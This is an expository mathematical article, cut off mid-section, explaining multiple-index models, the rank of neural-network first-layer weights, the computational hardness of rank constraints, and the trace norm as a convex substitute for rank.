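# Trace-norm penalties as a convex substitute for low-rank constraints on first-layer weights

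## The multiple-index model and the first layer of a network

A multiple-index model is a regression model in which the response depends on a high-dimensional input only through a few linear combinations of its coordinates. Statisticians have long used such models, and machine learning researchers now use them to study how neural networks find relevant features. A network that fits such a model needs first-layer weights only in the few relevant directions, so the matrix of those weights can have low rank. Rank is hard to optimise, so a common substitute is the trace norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values.

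Let the input x be a vector of d numbers and the response y a single number. The model is

y = g(P'x) + noise,

where P is a d by k matrix, k is much smaller than d, and P' is the transpose of P. The unknown function g of k variables is the link function. The k-dimensional subspace that the columns of P span is the index space. The function to estimate is f(x) = g(P'x), and it stays constant when x moves at right angles to the index space.

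For an example with d = 3 and k = 1, take P = (1, 2, −2)'/3 and g(z) = |z|, so that f(x) = |x_1 + 2x_2 − 2x_3|/3. The inputs (3, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1/2, −1) all have P'x = 1, so f equals 1 everywhere on the plane through them. Although f varies in only one direction, it depends on all three coordinates, so a method that selects individual coordinates could not discard any of them.

Liu and Liao (2020), in *Learning functions varying along a central subspace*, list practical cases. In one standard solar-cell model with five input parameters, the maximum power output depends on a single linear combination of them. Gene-expression data have thousands of coordinates, but a subspace of dimension one or two can be enough to classify tumour types.

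The data can determine the index space but not P and g separately. As Liu and Liao note, if Q is any k by k orthogonal matrix, then PQ with the link function g(Qz) gives the same f. The number k is also trivially ambiguous, because a function of one linear combination is also a function of two. Bruna and Hsu (2025, *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*) therefore take k to be the smallest number of linear combinations that can express f. The index space is then unique under mild conditions on the inputs (an open, convex support is enough).

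### A first layer of low rank

A network with one hidden layer of m neurons computes

f(x) = Σ_j η_j σ(w_j'x + b_j), with j running from 1 to m.

Here w_j holds the d input weights of neuron j, b_j is a constant term (the bias), η_j is the output weight, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function such as the ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z). The first-layer weight matrix W is the d by m matrix with columns w_1, ..., w_m.

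Suppose W has rank at most k. Then W = PA for some d by k matrix P with orthonormal columns and some k by m matrix A with columns a_1, ..., a_m. It follows that w_j'x = a_j'(P'x), and so

f(x) = Σ_j η_j σ(a_j'(P'x) + b_j) = g(P'x), where g(z) = Σ_j η_j σ(a_j'z + b_j).

A network with a rank-k first layer is thus a multiple-index model with at most k relevant directions, and its link function is a smaller network with k inputs. In the example above, since |z| = σ(z) + σ(−z) for the ReLU σ, two neurons with weights P and −P, zero biases and output weights of 1 compute f exactly, and W has rank one.

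Follain and Bach (2024), in *Enhanced Feature Learning via Regularisation*, reverse the implication: if the data follow a multiple-index model, one expects the first-layer weights to lie in a subspace of dimension at most k. This is sensible to expect of a good network, but it does not follow from the form of f. Adding a third neuron with input weights (1, 0, 0) and output weight zero to the example raises the rank of W from one to two without changing f. Deleting neurons whose output weight is zero is not enough to rule this out, because two neurons with the same input weights and bias but opposite output weights also cancel.

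The size of the weights in each direction can also mislead. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) considers f(x) = max(0, x_1) + max(0, x_2), which two neurons represent with W equal to the 2 by 2 identity. Adding a third neuron with input weights (1, 1) and output weight zero leaves the function unchanged, but changes WW' from the identity to the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The rank is still two, but the weights are now largest in the direction (1, 1).

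### The gradient outer product matrix and index rank

A measure of dimension that belongs to f itself has to come from the values of f, and gradients supply one. By the chain rule ∇f(x) = P∇g(P'x), so every gradient of f lies in the index space. The gradient outer product matrix is the average, over the distribution of the inputs, of the gradient times its transpose:

C_f = E[∇f(x)∇f(x)'] = P E[∇g(P'x)∇g(P'x)'] P'.

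Parkinson, Ongie and Willett (2025), in *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers*, define the index rank of f as the rank of the d by d matrix C_f. For a unit vector v, the number v'C_f v is the mean squared slope of f in the direction v, and if it is zero then f is constant along v. When k is the smallest number of directions needed to describe f, the range of C_f is the whole index space, because otherwise f would be constant along some direction in that space and k − 1 directions would be enough.

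In the three-dimensional example, the gradient is P where P'x is positive and −P where it is negative. Hence C_f = PP', which has rank one regardless of the network's spare neurons. Averaging the outer products rather than the gradients matters because, if the inputs are symmetric about the origin, the gradients average to zero and the direction is lost.

For a ReLU network, Parkinson and colleagues connect C_f to the weights. The gradient at x is the sum of η_j w_j over the neurons that are active at x, meaning those with w_j'x + b_j > 0. Averaging the outer products gives

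C_f = W D H D W',

where D is the diagonal matrix of output weights and H is the m by m matrix whose (i, j) entry is the probability that neurons i and j are both active. A product of matrices cannot have a higher rank than any of its factors, so the index rank of f is at most the rank of WD, and therefore at most the rank of W.

The rank of the weight matrix can always be reduced to the index rank without changing the function. Let Π be the orthogonal projection onto the range of C_f, and replace each w_j by Πw_j. If the inputs range over all of d-dimensional space, the new network's output at x is the old network's output at Πx, and f(Πx) = f(x) because f is constant in the directions that Π removes. On a bounded domain, Πx may fall outside the domain, and Parkinson and colleagues give a more delicate construction. Projection also cannot increase any singular value, so a penalty that grows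 with the singular values of W is no larger after the projection, while the fit to the data is the same. This is the main reason to expect that penalising a property of the weights will have a useful effect on the function.

One could instead estimate C_f directly from the gradients of a fitted function. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) analyses this approach for kernel ridge regression on inputs whose coordinates are all 1 or −1. In this setting, one can recover the index space from the fitted function with far less data than accurate prediction requires.

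### What low dimension buys

The statistical benefit is a faster minimax rate, which is the rate at which the worst-case error of the best possible estimator falls as the number of observations n grows. Call a function s-smooth if, roughly, it has s bounded derivatives. Over all s-smooth functions of d variables, the minimax mean squared error is of order n^(−2s/(2s+d)). Over those with only k relevant directions, it is of order n^(−2s/(2s+k)).

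Wu and Maggioni (2026), in *The Manifold-Index Model*, derive both rates from one calculation. They estimate f at a point by a local fit to the observations within distance b. The squared bias is of order b^(2s), because an s-smooth function can differ from its local approximation by order b^s. The variance is of order 1/(nb^d), because a ball of radius b in d dimensions contains about nb^d observations. Setting the two equal gives b of order n^(−1/(2s+d)) and the d-dimensional rate. If the index space is known, the neighbourhood only has to be narrow in its k directions and can extend freely in the others, along which f is constant. It then contains about nb^k observations, so k replaces d throughout.

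For d = 20, k = 2 and s = 2, with all constants set to one, the difference is as follows.

| | No structure (d = 20) | Two relevant directions (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | n^(−1/6) | n^(−2/3) |
| Squared error at n = 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| n needed for a squared error of 0.01 | 1,000,000,000,000 | 1,000 |

The calculation assumes a known index space, but in practice the space has to be learned from the same data. Parkinson and colleagues describe the k-dimensional rate as minimax without qualification. Wu and Maggioni more carefully note that Charles Stone conjectured in 1982 that the rate is optimal for multiple-index models, and that this has been proved for k = 1. For general k, Liu and Liao analyse an explicit method that looks for pairs of inputs between which the response hardly varies, since the line joining such a pair tends to point out of the index space. Under assumptions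 on the input distribution, the method's squared error is of order (n/log n)^(−2s/(2s+k)), which matches the k-dimensional rate up to a logarithmic factor.

Serdyukova (2026), in *Pointwise minimax lower bounds under a multi-index constraint*, shows that when estimating f at one fixed point, not knowing the directions unavoidably increases the squared error by a factor of (log n)^(2s/(2s+k)). With the numbers in the table and a million observations, that factor is just under 6, which is small compared with the thousandfold gain from k = 2. For single-index models, the factor disappears when the squared error is averaged over the inputs.

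A more serious reservation is that the table compares exponents and does not predict sample sizes. Wu and Maggioni point out that an error bound can have an exponent free of d and still carry a constant that grows exponentially with d. Bruna and Hsu expect about dk/ε² observations to be enough to find the index space to within ε, which is linear in d. However, the estimator behind that figure searches over a fine grid of subspaces and is generally intractable to compute.

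### Index space and principal components

Principal component analysis also reduces d dimensions to a few, but it uses only the inputs. It finds the directions in which the inputs vary most, whereas the index space consists of the directions in which the response varies. Suppose three independent inputs have standard deviations 10, 1 and 1, and f depends only on the third. Keeping only the leading principal component retains the first input and discards the third. If the inputs have equal variance in all directions, principal component analysis cannot distinguish one direction from another.

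Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the failure with a function of two inputs that varies in one direction. A network trained on the first principal component could not recover that direction, but one with extra linear layers, trained on both inputs, came close.

Low-dimensional inputs can bring a similar improvement in rate. *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions* (2026) shows that if the inputs lie on a low-dimensional set, the dimension of that set replaces d in the exponent (up to logarithms), even for a function with no special structure. In a multiple-index model, the improvement comes from the structure of f, and the inputs may fill the whole space.

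### Penalised empirical risk minimisation

Training a network means choosing its weights to fit observations (x_1, y_1), ..., (x_n, y_n). The empirical risk is the average loss on these observations, for instance the average squared error. A wide network can make it very small by fitting the noise, so a common remedy is to minimise

(1/n) Σ_i ℓ(y_i, f(x_i)) + λΩ(W),

where ℓ is the loss, Ω is a penalty that is large for the kind of weights one wants to avoid, and λ > 0 sets the balance between the two. To favour few relevant directions, the obvious choice of Ω is the rank of W.

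Convexity largely determines whether such a problem is tractable. A function F is convex if F(tA + (1−t)B) ≤ tF(A) + (1−t)F(B) for all A and B and every t between 0 and 1. Every local minimum of a convex function is a global minimum, so a descent method cannot get stuck at a poor one. Rank is not convex, and a network's loss is generally not convex in its first-layer weights either, so replacing rank with a convex penalty makes only one of the two terms convex.

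The singular value decomposition makes rank easier to work with. It writes any matrix of rank r as

W = σ_1 u_1 v_1' + ... + σ_r u_r v_r',

where the u_i are orthonormal vectors of length d, the v_i are orthonormal vectors of length m, and the singular values σ_1 ≥ ... ≥ σ_r are positive (the subscript distinguishes them from the activation σ). The vectors u_1, ..., u_r span the same subspace as the neurons' weight vectors, and Bruna and Hsu describe that span as a natural proxy for the index space. In the three-dimensional example, the two-neuron network has one non-zero singular value, 1.41. With the idle third neuron there are two, 1.48 and 0.90, so the trace norm rises from 1.41 to 2.38 for no gain in fit.

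The number of relevant directions k is usually unknown. Constraining W to have rank at most k requires a value for k, as does any method that estimates C_f and keeps the k leading eigenvectors. With a penalty, the analyst instead chooses λ, typically by comparing prediction errors on held-out data, and the fitted weights determine the number of directions.

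## Why a rank constraint on the weights is hard to optimise

Rank is a whole number, so it can only change in jumps. If we multiply the idle neuron's input weights by t in the three-neuron network from the earlier example, the singular values of W change continuously with t, but its rank is two for every non-zero t and one at t = 0.

Gradient methods cannot use the rank function. Almost every d by m matrix has the largest possible rank, min(d, m), and so does every matrix close enough to it, so the gradient of the rank is zero there. At matrices of lower rank, an arbitrarily small change can raise the rank, so the gradient does not exist. From a random start, gradient descent on the empirical risk plus λ rank(W) therefore takes the same steps as gradient descent on the risk alone.

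Constraining rank(W) ≤ k avoids differentiating the rank, but the matrices that satisfy the constraint do not form a convex set. For example, the 2 by 2 diagonal matrices diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1) both have rank one, but their average has rank two. By the singular value decomposition, any matrix of rank r is the average of the r rank-one matrices rσ_i u_i v_i', so the smallest convex set containing all rank-one matrices is the set of all matrices. A convex substitute for the constraint must therefore also limit the size of the matrices.

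Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019) describe the geometry in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*. The matrices of rank at most k are the solutions of a system of polynomial equations (for 2 by 2 matrices and k = 1, the single equation w_11 w_22 = w_12 w_21). They form a curved surface of dimension k(d + m − k). For d = 20, m = 100 and k = 2, this surface has dimension 236 within the 2,000-dimensional space of all weight matrices. It is smooth where the rank is exactly k and has singular points, like the tip of a cone, where the rank is lower.

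### Hardness results and their scope

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

The best-known hardness result concerns affine rank minimisation, the problem of finding the lowest-rank matrix that satisfies given linear equations. Recht, Fazel and Parrilo (2007), in *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization*, point out that this includes the problem of finding the sparsest vector that satisfies given linear equations, which is NP-hard. If some of the equations force every off-diagonal entry to be zero, the rank is the number of non-zero diagonal entries, so minimising it means finding the sparsest diagonal that satisfies the remaining equations. Every exact algorithm they knew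 of for the general problem took at least doubly exponential time. Meka, Jain and Dhillon (2009), in *Guaranteed Rank Minimization via Singular Value Projection*, add that even approximating the minimum rank is NP-hard.

Here the rank is unknown, so one might hope that fixing k in advance would help. Gillis and Glineur (2010), in *Low-Rank Matrix Approximation with Weights or Missing Data is NP-hard*, show that it does not, even for k = 1. They consider minimising

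Σ_ij S_ij (M_ij − X_ij)²

over matrices X of rank at most one, where M is a given matrix and the S_ij ≥ 0 are given weights. The problem is NP-hard when the entries of M are 0 or 1 and the weights lie between 0 and 1. It is also NP-hard when the entries of M lie between 0 and 1 and the weights are 0 or 1, in which case a zero weight marks a missing entry.

Their proof starts from the NP-hard problem of finding the largest fully connected pair of groups in a bipartite graph, meaning a group of left nodes and a group of right nodes with every possible edge between them. Let M record which left nodes have edges to which right nodes. A rank-one matrix of zeros and ones is a block of ones, which corresponds to one group of left nodes and one group of right nodes. Large weights on the zeros of M force the approximation X to be nearly zero there, so the block can only cover pairs of nodes that have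 an edge. The best rank-one approximation therefore identifies the largest fully connected pair of groups, so finding it is also NP-hard. Smaller fully connected pairs that cannot be extended correspond to local minima, and one 3 by 3 example has four.

The theorems concern the worst case and a very fine tolerance. The first rules out an efficient algorithm that always comes within 2^(−11)(dm)^(−6) of the optimal value for a d by m matrix, which is about 5 × 10^(−16) for a 10 by 10 matrix. It leaves open whether an efficient algorithm can find a coarser approximation or solve typical instances. The hardness also depends on noise, since it is easy to decide whether some rank-one matrix matches all the observed entries exactly.

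Missing entries can also leave the problem without a solution. Suppose M has rows (1, ?) and (0, 1). The rank-one matrix with rows (1, 1/ε) and (ε, 1) has error ε², which tends to zero as ε does, while the entry 1/ε grows without limit. No rank-one matrix has an error of exactly zero, so the minimum is never attained.

These theorems are about matrices, but the missing-data problem already arises in a layer of linear units. Suppose each of m linear units predicts its own response from the same d inputs, and the observations are the d coordinate vectors. The output of unit j on the i-th vector is W_ij, so fitting the available responses with rank(W) ≤ 1 is rank-one approximation with missing entries. The loss is a convex quadratic function of W, so the constraint alone makes the problem hard.

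### Why truncating the singular values is not enough

When all the weights S_ij equal one, the rank-constrained problem has an exact solution that is quick to compute. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the best approximation of M by a matrix of rank at most k keeps the k largest terms of M's singular value decomposition and drops the rest. If M has singular values 3, 2 and 1, the best rank-two approximation drops the term with singular value 1 and has a squared error of 1. The theorem holds because rotating the rows and columns leaves the sum of squared errors unchanged, so one can rotate M into diagonal form and then only has to choose which diagonal entries to keep.

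Unequal weights generally break this symmetry. Gillis and Glineur note an exception when S has rank one, because rescaling the rows and columns then turns the weighted problem into the ordinary one. Changing the loss can also break the symmetry. Trager and colleagues study linear networks with a narrow middle layer, which compute exactly the linear maps of bounded rank. They show that every local minimum is global with squared error, but that there can be many bad local minima with other smooth convex losses.

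A nonlinear network is even further from the Eckart–Young setting, because there is no target matrix M to approximate. Training without a constraint and then truncating the fitted W gives the closest matrix of rank k, which need not be the one that predicts best. For example, dividing a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias by 100 and multiplying its output weight by 100 leaves the network's function unchanged. If only that neuron uses some direction, that direction may now have a tiny singular value, and truncation would delete it.

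### Methods that keep the constraint

Follain and Bach dismiss a direct rank constraint as impractical to optimise, which is fair in the worst case. Researchers do use direct methods, however, and some have guarantees. All direct methods require a value for the rank bound k.

The simplest is a bottleneck. Write W = UV', where U is d by k and V is m by k. Every matrix of rank at most k has this form, so ordinary gradient descent on U and V enforces the constraint automatically. In the network, U is an extra linear layer with k units placed before the nonlinear one. For d = 1,000, m = 500 and k = 3, the two factors have 4,500 entries instead of the 500,000 in W. (Penalising the squared entries of U and V leads back to the trace norm, as the next section explains.)

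The factorisation has stationary points of its own. When U and V are both zero, the gradient with respect to each is zero whatever the loss, because each gradient contains the other factor. If the loss is half the squared distance from UV' to diag(1, 0), with k = 1, this point is a saddle, since increasing the first entries of U and V together lowers the loss. For linear networks with a convex loss, Trager and colleagues prove that a factorisation adds no bad local minima beyond those of the constrained problem. The factorisation does not remove those minima either, and the result does not cover nonlinear activations.

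Projected gradient descent works on W directly. Each iteration takes a gradient step, which usually raises the rank, and then replaces the result with its best rank-k approximation. Meka and colleagues call this method singular value projection and analyse it for linear measurements of an unknown matrix of rank k. They assume that, for every matrix of rank at most 2k, the squared length of the vector of measurements is within a factor of 1 ± δ of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. If δ is below 1/3 and there is no noise, the method recovers the unknown matrix exactly. Each iteration multiplies the squared residual by at most 2δ/(1 − δ), which is one half when δ = 1/5.

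This is compatible with NP-hardness because the assumption excludes the hard instances. Observing single entries of a matrix does not satisfy the assumption, and Meka and colleagues could only conjecture exact recovery in that case. A later survey, *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2018), reports a proof that the method also converges quickly in that case once the sample is large enough. Neither guarantee applies to a network, because its output is not linear in W.

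For a general smooth loss, the guarantees are weaker. Olikier, Gallivan and Absil (2022), in *Low-rank optimization methods based on projected projected-gradient descent*, call the problem intractable in general and aim only for stationary points, where no small move within the constraint lowers the loss to first order. Projected gradient descent achieves this, but each iteration may require the leading singular vectors of a full-rank d by m matrix. A variant that needs less computation per iteration first projects the gradient onto the directions tangent to the surface, so that the matrix to truncate has rank at most 2k. This variant can converge to a singular point that is not stationary, even though the usual measure of progress tends to zero. Olikier and colleagues restore the guarantee by also trying steps from lower-rank approximations of the current matrix. *Finding stationary points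 on bounded-rank matrices* (2021) shows that the second derivatives of the loss with respect to U and V also give a direction for escaping such points. This method requires computing the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix with (d + m)k rows (4,500 in the example above) at every iteration. All of these theorems assume a differentiable loss, which excludes ReLU networks.

A third approach drops W and optimises the d by k matrix P. *Learning Multi-Index Models with Hyper-Kernel Ridge Regression* (Huang, Labarrière and colleagues, 2025) applies kernel ridge regression, a penalised least-squares fit over a space of smooth functions, to the k numbers P'x. The best fit for a fixed P has a closed form, but choosing P is a non-convex problem.

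In their error bound, d appears only as a factor, not in the exponent. Under favourable assumptions the squared error is nearly of order n^(−r/(r+k)), where r is the smoothness of the kernel. With k = 2 and r = 2 the exponent is 1/2, compared with the 2/3 conjectured to be optimal. However, the bound holds for the global minimiser, and they prove only that their algorithms converge to a critical point, under conditions on the kernel. In their experiments the algorithm that solves for the best fit at each step tended to get stuck in local minima, so they drew ten random starting matrices and chose among them using validation data.

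Huang and colleagues also examine the effect of choosing the wrong k. In simulations with d = 50 and three relevant directions, setting k too low severely reduced accuracy, but setting it too high was fairly safe and often worked better than the true value. On larger samples, 20 directions consistently beat three, although using all 50 was inefficient for a fixed amount of computation. They prove that choosing k and the penalty level on held-out data preserves the error rate. This requires a separate non-convex fit for each combination, so testing 50 values of k and ten penalty levels takes 500 fits.

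### What remains hard without the constraint

Replacing rank with a convex penalty removes the difficulties described so far, but the loss is still non-convex in W. In the two-neuron network for the running example, the first-layer matrices (P, −P) and (−P, P) both give f(x) = |P'x| exactly, since they differ only in the order of the neurons. Their average is the zero matrix, for which the network outputs zero everywhere. The risk is therefore higher at the midpoint than at either end, and a small convex penalty cannot offset the difference. Some networks with quadratic activations avoid this problem.

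Other ways of writing the function can run into the same difficulty, because with Gaussian inputs some link functions are hard for broad classes of algorithms to learn. Bruna and Hsu explain why in the case of a single relevant direction by expanding the link function g in Hermite polynomials. Up to scaling, these are z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on, and they are uncorrelated when z is Gaussian. The information exponent p is the lowest order above zero that appears in the expansion. Let c be the cosine of the angle between a trial direction and the true one. For small c, the correlation between their predictions varies as c^p, so its slope is of order c^(p−1).

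A random direction in d dimensions has c of order 1/√d, so the initial slope is of order d^(−(p−1)/2). Sampling noise in the gradient is of order √(d/n), so the slope dominates once n is well above d^p. For g(z) = z³ − 3z, where p = 3, and d = 1,000, d^p is a billion observations. Better algorithms need on the order of d^(p/2) observations, about 32,000 here, and no method based only on correlations with the response can improve on that order.

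Transforming the response first can lower the exponent p. If y = z³ − 3z, then y² is correlated with z² − 1, so squaring the response reduces p from three to two. Gradient descent can have a similar effect without an explicit transformation when it uses the same observations twice, because the second gradient depends nonlinearly on y.

The generative exponent, p*, is the lowest exponent that any transformation can achieve. Bruna and Hsu report that statistical-query and low-degree polynomial methods, two broad classes that include spectral methods and gradient descent, need about d^(p*/2) observations. Suppose the response is the sign of z_1 z_2 z_3, where the z_i are relevant coordinates. The response is independent of any one or two of them, so p* = 3 and these algorithms need on the order of d^(3/2) observations, whereas an exhaustive search needs only on the order of d. These bounds do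 not cover every algorithm, but adding a penalty on W does not avoid them, because the penalty depends only on the weights and adds no information about the data.

Such link functions are unusual. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* that p* is at most two for all polynomials and piecewise linear functions. They prove that gradient descent on a two-layer network can then learn a large class of multiple-index models from roughly d observations in roughly d² time, without a rank constraint or a trace-norm penalty. They train W first, then train the output weights on fresh data with new random biases.

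The proof relies on very small initial weights. The network's output is then close to zero, and each gradient step, combined with suitable weight decay, approximately multiplies every neuron's weight vector by the same matrix,

(1/n) Σ_i ℓ_i x_i x_i',

where ℓ_i is the derivative of the loss at observation i with respect to the prediction, taken at a prediction of zero. With unlimited data this matrix has rank k and its range is the index space. Repeated multiplication therefore amplifies the relevant directions and suppresses the noise. After T steps the noise has shrunk enough if n is at least of order d^(1+1/T), ignoring other factors. For d = 1,000 that is a million observations for one step and 10,000 for three. Too many steps do harm, because all the neurons end up pointing in the strongest direction and the others disappear. The first layer has to stop at an intermediate time, which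 increases with d roughly as √(log d).

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The inputs are standard Gaussian, and the response is a polynomial of k linear combinations, without noise. Both k and the degree stay fixed as d grows.
- The activation is smooth with zero slope at the origin, which excludes the ReLU.
- The limiting matrix has k positive eigenvalues, so all relevant directions are visible from the start. Functions for which some directions become detectable only after others are known do not qualify.

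The third assumption depends on the loss as well as the link function. For a sum of two fourth-order Hermite polynomials, squared error gives a matrix with no signal, but the Huber loss, which grows linearly for large errors, can satisfy the assumption.

"Roughly d" also leaves out large factors. Zhang and colleagues require n to be a constant times κ²(log d)² d^(1+2√(log κ/log d)), where κ is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest non-zero one. For d = 1,000 and κ = 2, this is about 15,000 times d, which is more than d², even before multiplying by the unspecified constant. The theorem therefore describes how the requirement grows with d but is not useful for choosing sample sizes in practice.

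## The trace norm and why it stands in for rank

The trace norm of a matrix, which many papers call the nuclear norm, is the sum of its singular values:

‖W‖_tr = σ_1 + ... + σ_r.

Rank counts the non-zero singular values, whereas the trace norm adds them up, so it has no jumps. If the idle neuron in the earlier three-neuron example has input weights (t, 0, 0), the rank drops only when t reaches zero. But the trace norm, √(2 + 8t/3 + t²), falls steadily as t does, so a descent method can follow its slope.

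The trace norm also has a form that refers directly to the neurons. The d by d matrix WW' is the sum of w_j w_j' over all neurons, and its non-zero eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values of W. Its square root (WW')^(1/2) has the same eigenvectors, with the singular values themselves as eigenvalues. Hence

‖W‖_tr = tr((WW')^(1/2)) = tr((Σ_j w_j w_j')^(1/2)),

and Follain and Bach write the penalty on first-layer weights in this last form.

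The square root is essential because it makes the trace norm depend on the directions of the neurons' weight vectors as well as their lengths. Without it, tr(WW') is the sum of the squared singular values, which equals the sum of the squared weights (the squared Frobenius norm, ‖W‖_F²). This is the ordinary weight decay penalty, and it depends only on the vectors' lengths. For three unit vectors, it is 3 whatever their directions, while the trace norm is 1.73 if they are parallel and 3 if they are at right angles.

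### Convexity

The trace norm is convex even though individual singular values need not be. For example, the smaller singular value is 0 for both diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1), but 1/2 for their average.

The proof uses the largest singular value. Write ‖Y‖_op for the largest singular value of Y, which is also the largest value of u'Yv over unit vectors u and v. The two norms are dual, meaning that

‖W‖_tr = max tr(Y'W) over all Y with ‖Y‖_op ≤ 1.

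Recht and colleagues derive this from the duality theory of semidefinite programming, but the singular value decomposition is enough to prove it. Substituting the decomposition for W gives tr(Y'W) = Σ_i σ_i u_i'Yv_i. Each u_i'Yv_i is at most 1, so the sum is at most σ_1 + ... + σ_r, and the choice Y = Σ_i u_i v_i' attains that value.

For a fixed Y, the expression tr(Y'W) is linear in W. So for any A and B, and any t between 0 and 1,

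tr(Y'(tA + (1−t)B)) = t tr(Y'A) + (1−t) tr(Y'B) ≤ t‖A‖_tr + (1−t)‖B‖_tr.

Taking the maximum of the left side over Y gives the trace norm of tA + (1−t)B, which proves convexity.

### The largest convex function below rank

The usual reason to prefer the trace norm to weight decay, which is also convex, is a theorem in *A Rank Minimization Heuristic with Application to Minimum Order System Approximation* (Fazel, Hindi and Boyd, 2001). On the set of matrices whose largest singular value is at most 1, the trace norm is the convex envelope of rank, meaning the largest convex function that never exceeds rank on that set.

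Half of this is immediate, since r singular values of at most 1 cannot add up to more than r. To show that no larger convex function fits below rank, Fazel and colleagues compute a conjugate function twice. The conjugate of rank on this set is

c(Y) = max [tr(Y'X) − rank(X)] over all X with ‖X‖_op ≤ 1.

Von Neumann's trace inequality bounds tr(Y'X) by the sum of the products of the ordered singular values of Y and X, with equality when the two matrices share their singular vectors. The best X of rank r therefore has r singular values equal to 1, and the bracket becomes the sum of (σ_i(Y) − 1) over the r largest singular values of Y. Choosing r to include only the positive terms gives c(Y) = Σ_i max(0, σ_i(Y) − 1).

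The conjugate of c at a matrix Z in the set is the maximum over Y of Σ_i [σ_i(Z)s_i − max(0, s_i − 1)], where the s_i are the singular values of Y. Since σ_i(Z) is at most 1, raising s_i above 1 never increases the sum. The maximum is therefore reached when every s_i is 1, and it equals Σ_i σ_i(Z), the trace norm of Z. By a standard result of convex analysis, whose conditions hold here, conjugating a function twice gives its convex envelope.

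An example shows the same thing more directly. The matrix diag(1, 1, 0.1) is a weighted average of two simpler ones:

diag(1, 1, 0.1) = 0.1 × diag(1, 1, 1) + 0.9 × diag(1, 1, 0).

The matrix diag(1, 1, 0.1) equals 0.1 × diag(1, 1, 1) + 0.9 × diag(1, 1, 0), a weighted average of matrices with ranks 3 and 2. A convex function that never exceeds rank can therefore be at most 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.1 at diag(1, 1, 0.1), which is the trace norm of that matrix. Any matrix with spectral norm at most 1 can be split this way, which gives a second proof that the trace norm is the largest convex function that never exceeds rank on that set.

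The theorem fails without the limit on the largest singular value. Over all matrices, the convex envelope of rank is zero everywhere. This is because rank never exceeds min(d, m), and a convex function bounded above on the whole space must be constant. The trace norm is also not a lower bound on rank for matrices that exceed the limit. For example, multiplying diag(1, 1, 0.1) by 100 raises the trace norm to 210 but leaves the rank at 3.

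If the limit is M instead of 1, the envelope is ‖W‖_tr/M. Taking M to be the largest singular value of W itself gives a bound that holds for every non-zero matrix:

rank(W) ≥ ‖W‖_tr / ‖W‖_op.

The trace norm of W divided by its largest singular value is a lower bound on the rank. For diag(1, 1, 0.1), which has rank 3, the bound is 2.1, and rounding up happens to give the correct rank. For diag(1, 0.1, 0.1), which also has rank 3, the bound is 1.2, which rounds up to only 2. The bound is exact only when all the non-zero singular values are equal. The ratio does not depend on the scale of W, but it is not convex, so it cannot replace the trace norm as a penalty.

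When a limit M is known, the theorem can be used to check the answer. Fazel and colleagues point out that the smallest trace norm among the allowed matrices, divided by M, is a lower bound on the smallest rank, and that the rank of the matrix that minimises the trace norm is an upper bound. If the two bounds agree after the lower one is rounded up, that matrix has the lowest possible rank.

A network's first layer has no such limit. In a ReLU network, applying the previous section's rescaling by 100 to every neuron divides the trace norm of W by 100 without changing the function. So if the output weights are free, a penalty on W alone can be made arbitrarily small at any rank. An estimator has to fix the scale another way, for example by penalising the output weights as well.

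### Why some singular values become exactly zero

The shape of the set ‖W‖_tr ≤ 1 helps explain why minimising the trace norm tends to produce low-rank matrices. The envelope theorem does not explain this, because it only compares the values of two functions.

As the previous section noted, the smallest convex set that contains all rank-one matrices is the set of all matrices. If we include only the rank-one matrices uv' with u and v unit vectors, the smallest convex set that contains them is the set of matrices with trace norm at most 1. *Rank, Trace-Norm and Max-Norm* (Srebro and Shraibman, 2005) derives this from the singular value decomposition. If the singular values of W sum to 1, then W = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_i' is an average of the matrices u_i v_i' with weights σ_i.

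The corners of the set ‖W‖_tr ≤ 1 are thus rank-one matrices, and a linear function always reaches its maximum at a corner. For example, with G = diag(3, 2), the matrix in this set that maximises tr(G'W) is diag(1, 0), which has rank one. The set ‖W‖_F ≤ 1 is a round ball without corners, and the maximum there is at about diag(0.83, 0.55), which has rank two. A training loss is not linear, so its minimum over the trace-norm set may be a weighted average of several corners, but often of only a few.

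Bach (2007), in *Consistency of trace norm minimization*, describes the trace norm as the matrix counterpart of the l1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Statisticians penalise the l1 norm to make some regression coefficients exactly zero. The trace norm is the l1 norm of a matrix's singular values, and for a diagonal matrix it equals the l1 norm of the diagonal entries.

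The slope of the penalty also shows the effect. In the three-neuron example, the trace norm rises by about 0.94t for small t, whereas the sum of squared weights, 2 + t², rises by only t². If the third neuron has a non-zero output weight and raising t from zero would reduce the empirical risk at a rate of 0.5λ, the best t under the trace-norm penalty is exactly zero, because the penalty would grow at 0.94λ. With a penalty of λ times the sum of squared weights, the best t is 0.25.

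Similarly, for a whole matrix, at a minimum of the penalised risk, the gradient of the empirical risk with respect to W has singular values equal to λ along the directions where W has nonzero singular values, and at most λ along the rest. So W = 0 can be a minimum only if every singular value of the gradient there is at most λ. When the risk is convex in W, these conditions also guarantee a global minimum.

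### Soft-thresholding of singular values

Ordinary gradient steps rarely land on exact zeros, because the trace norm has no gradient at matrices of less than full rank. The proximal step deals with this. It first takes a gradient step on the loss alone, which leads to some matrix Y, and then replaces Y with the matrix X that minimises

½‖X − Y‖_F² + τ‖X‖_tr,

where τ is λ times the step size.

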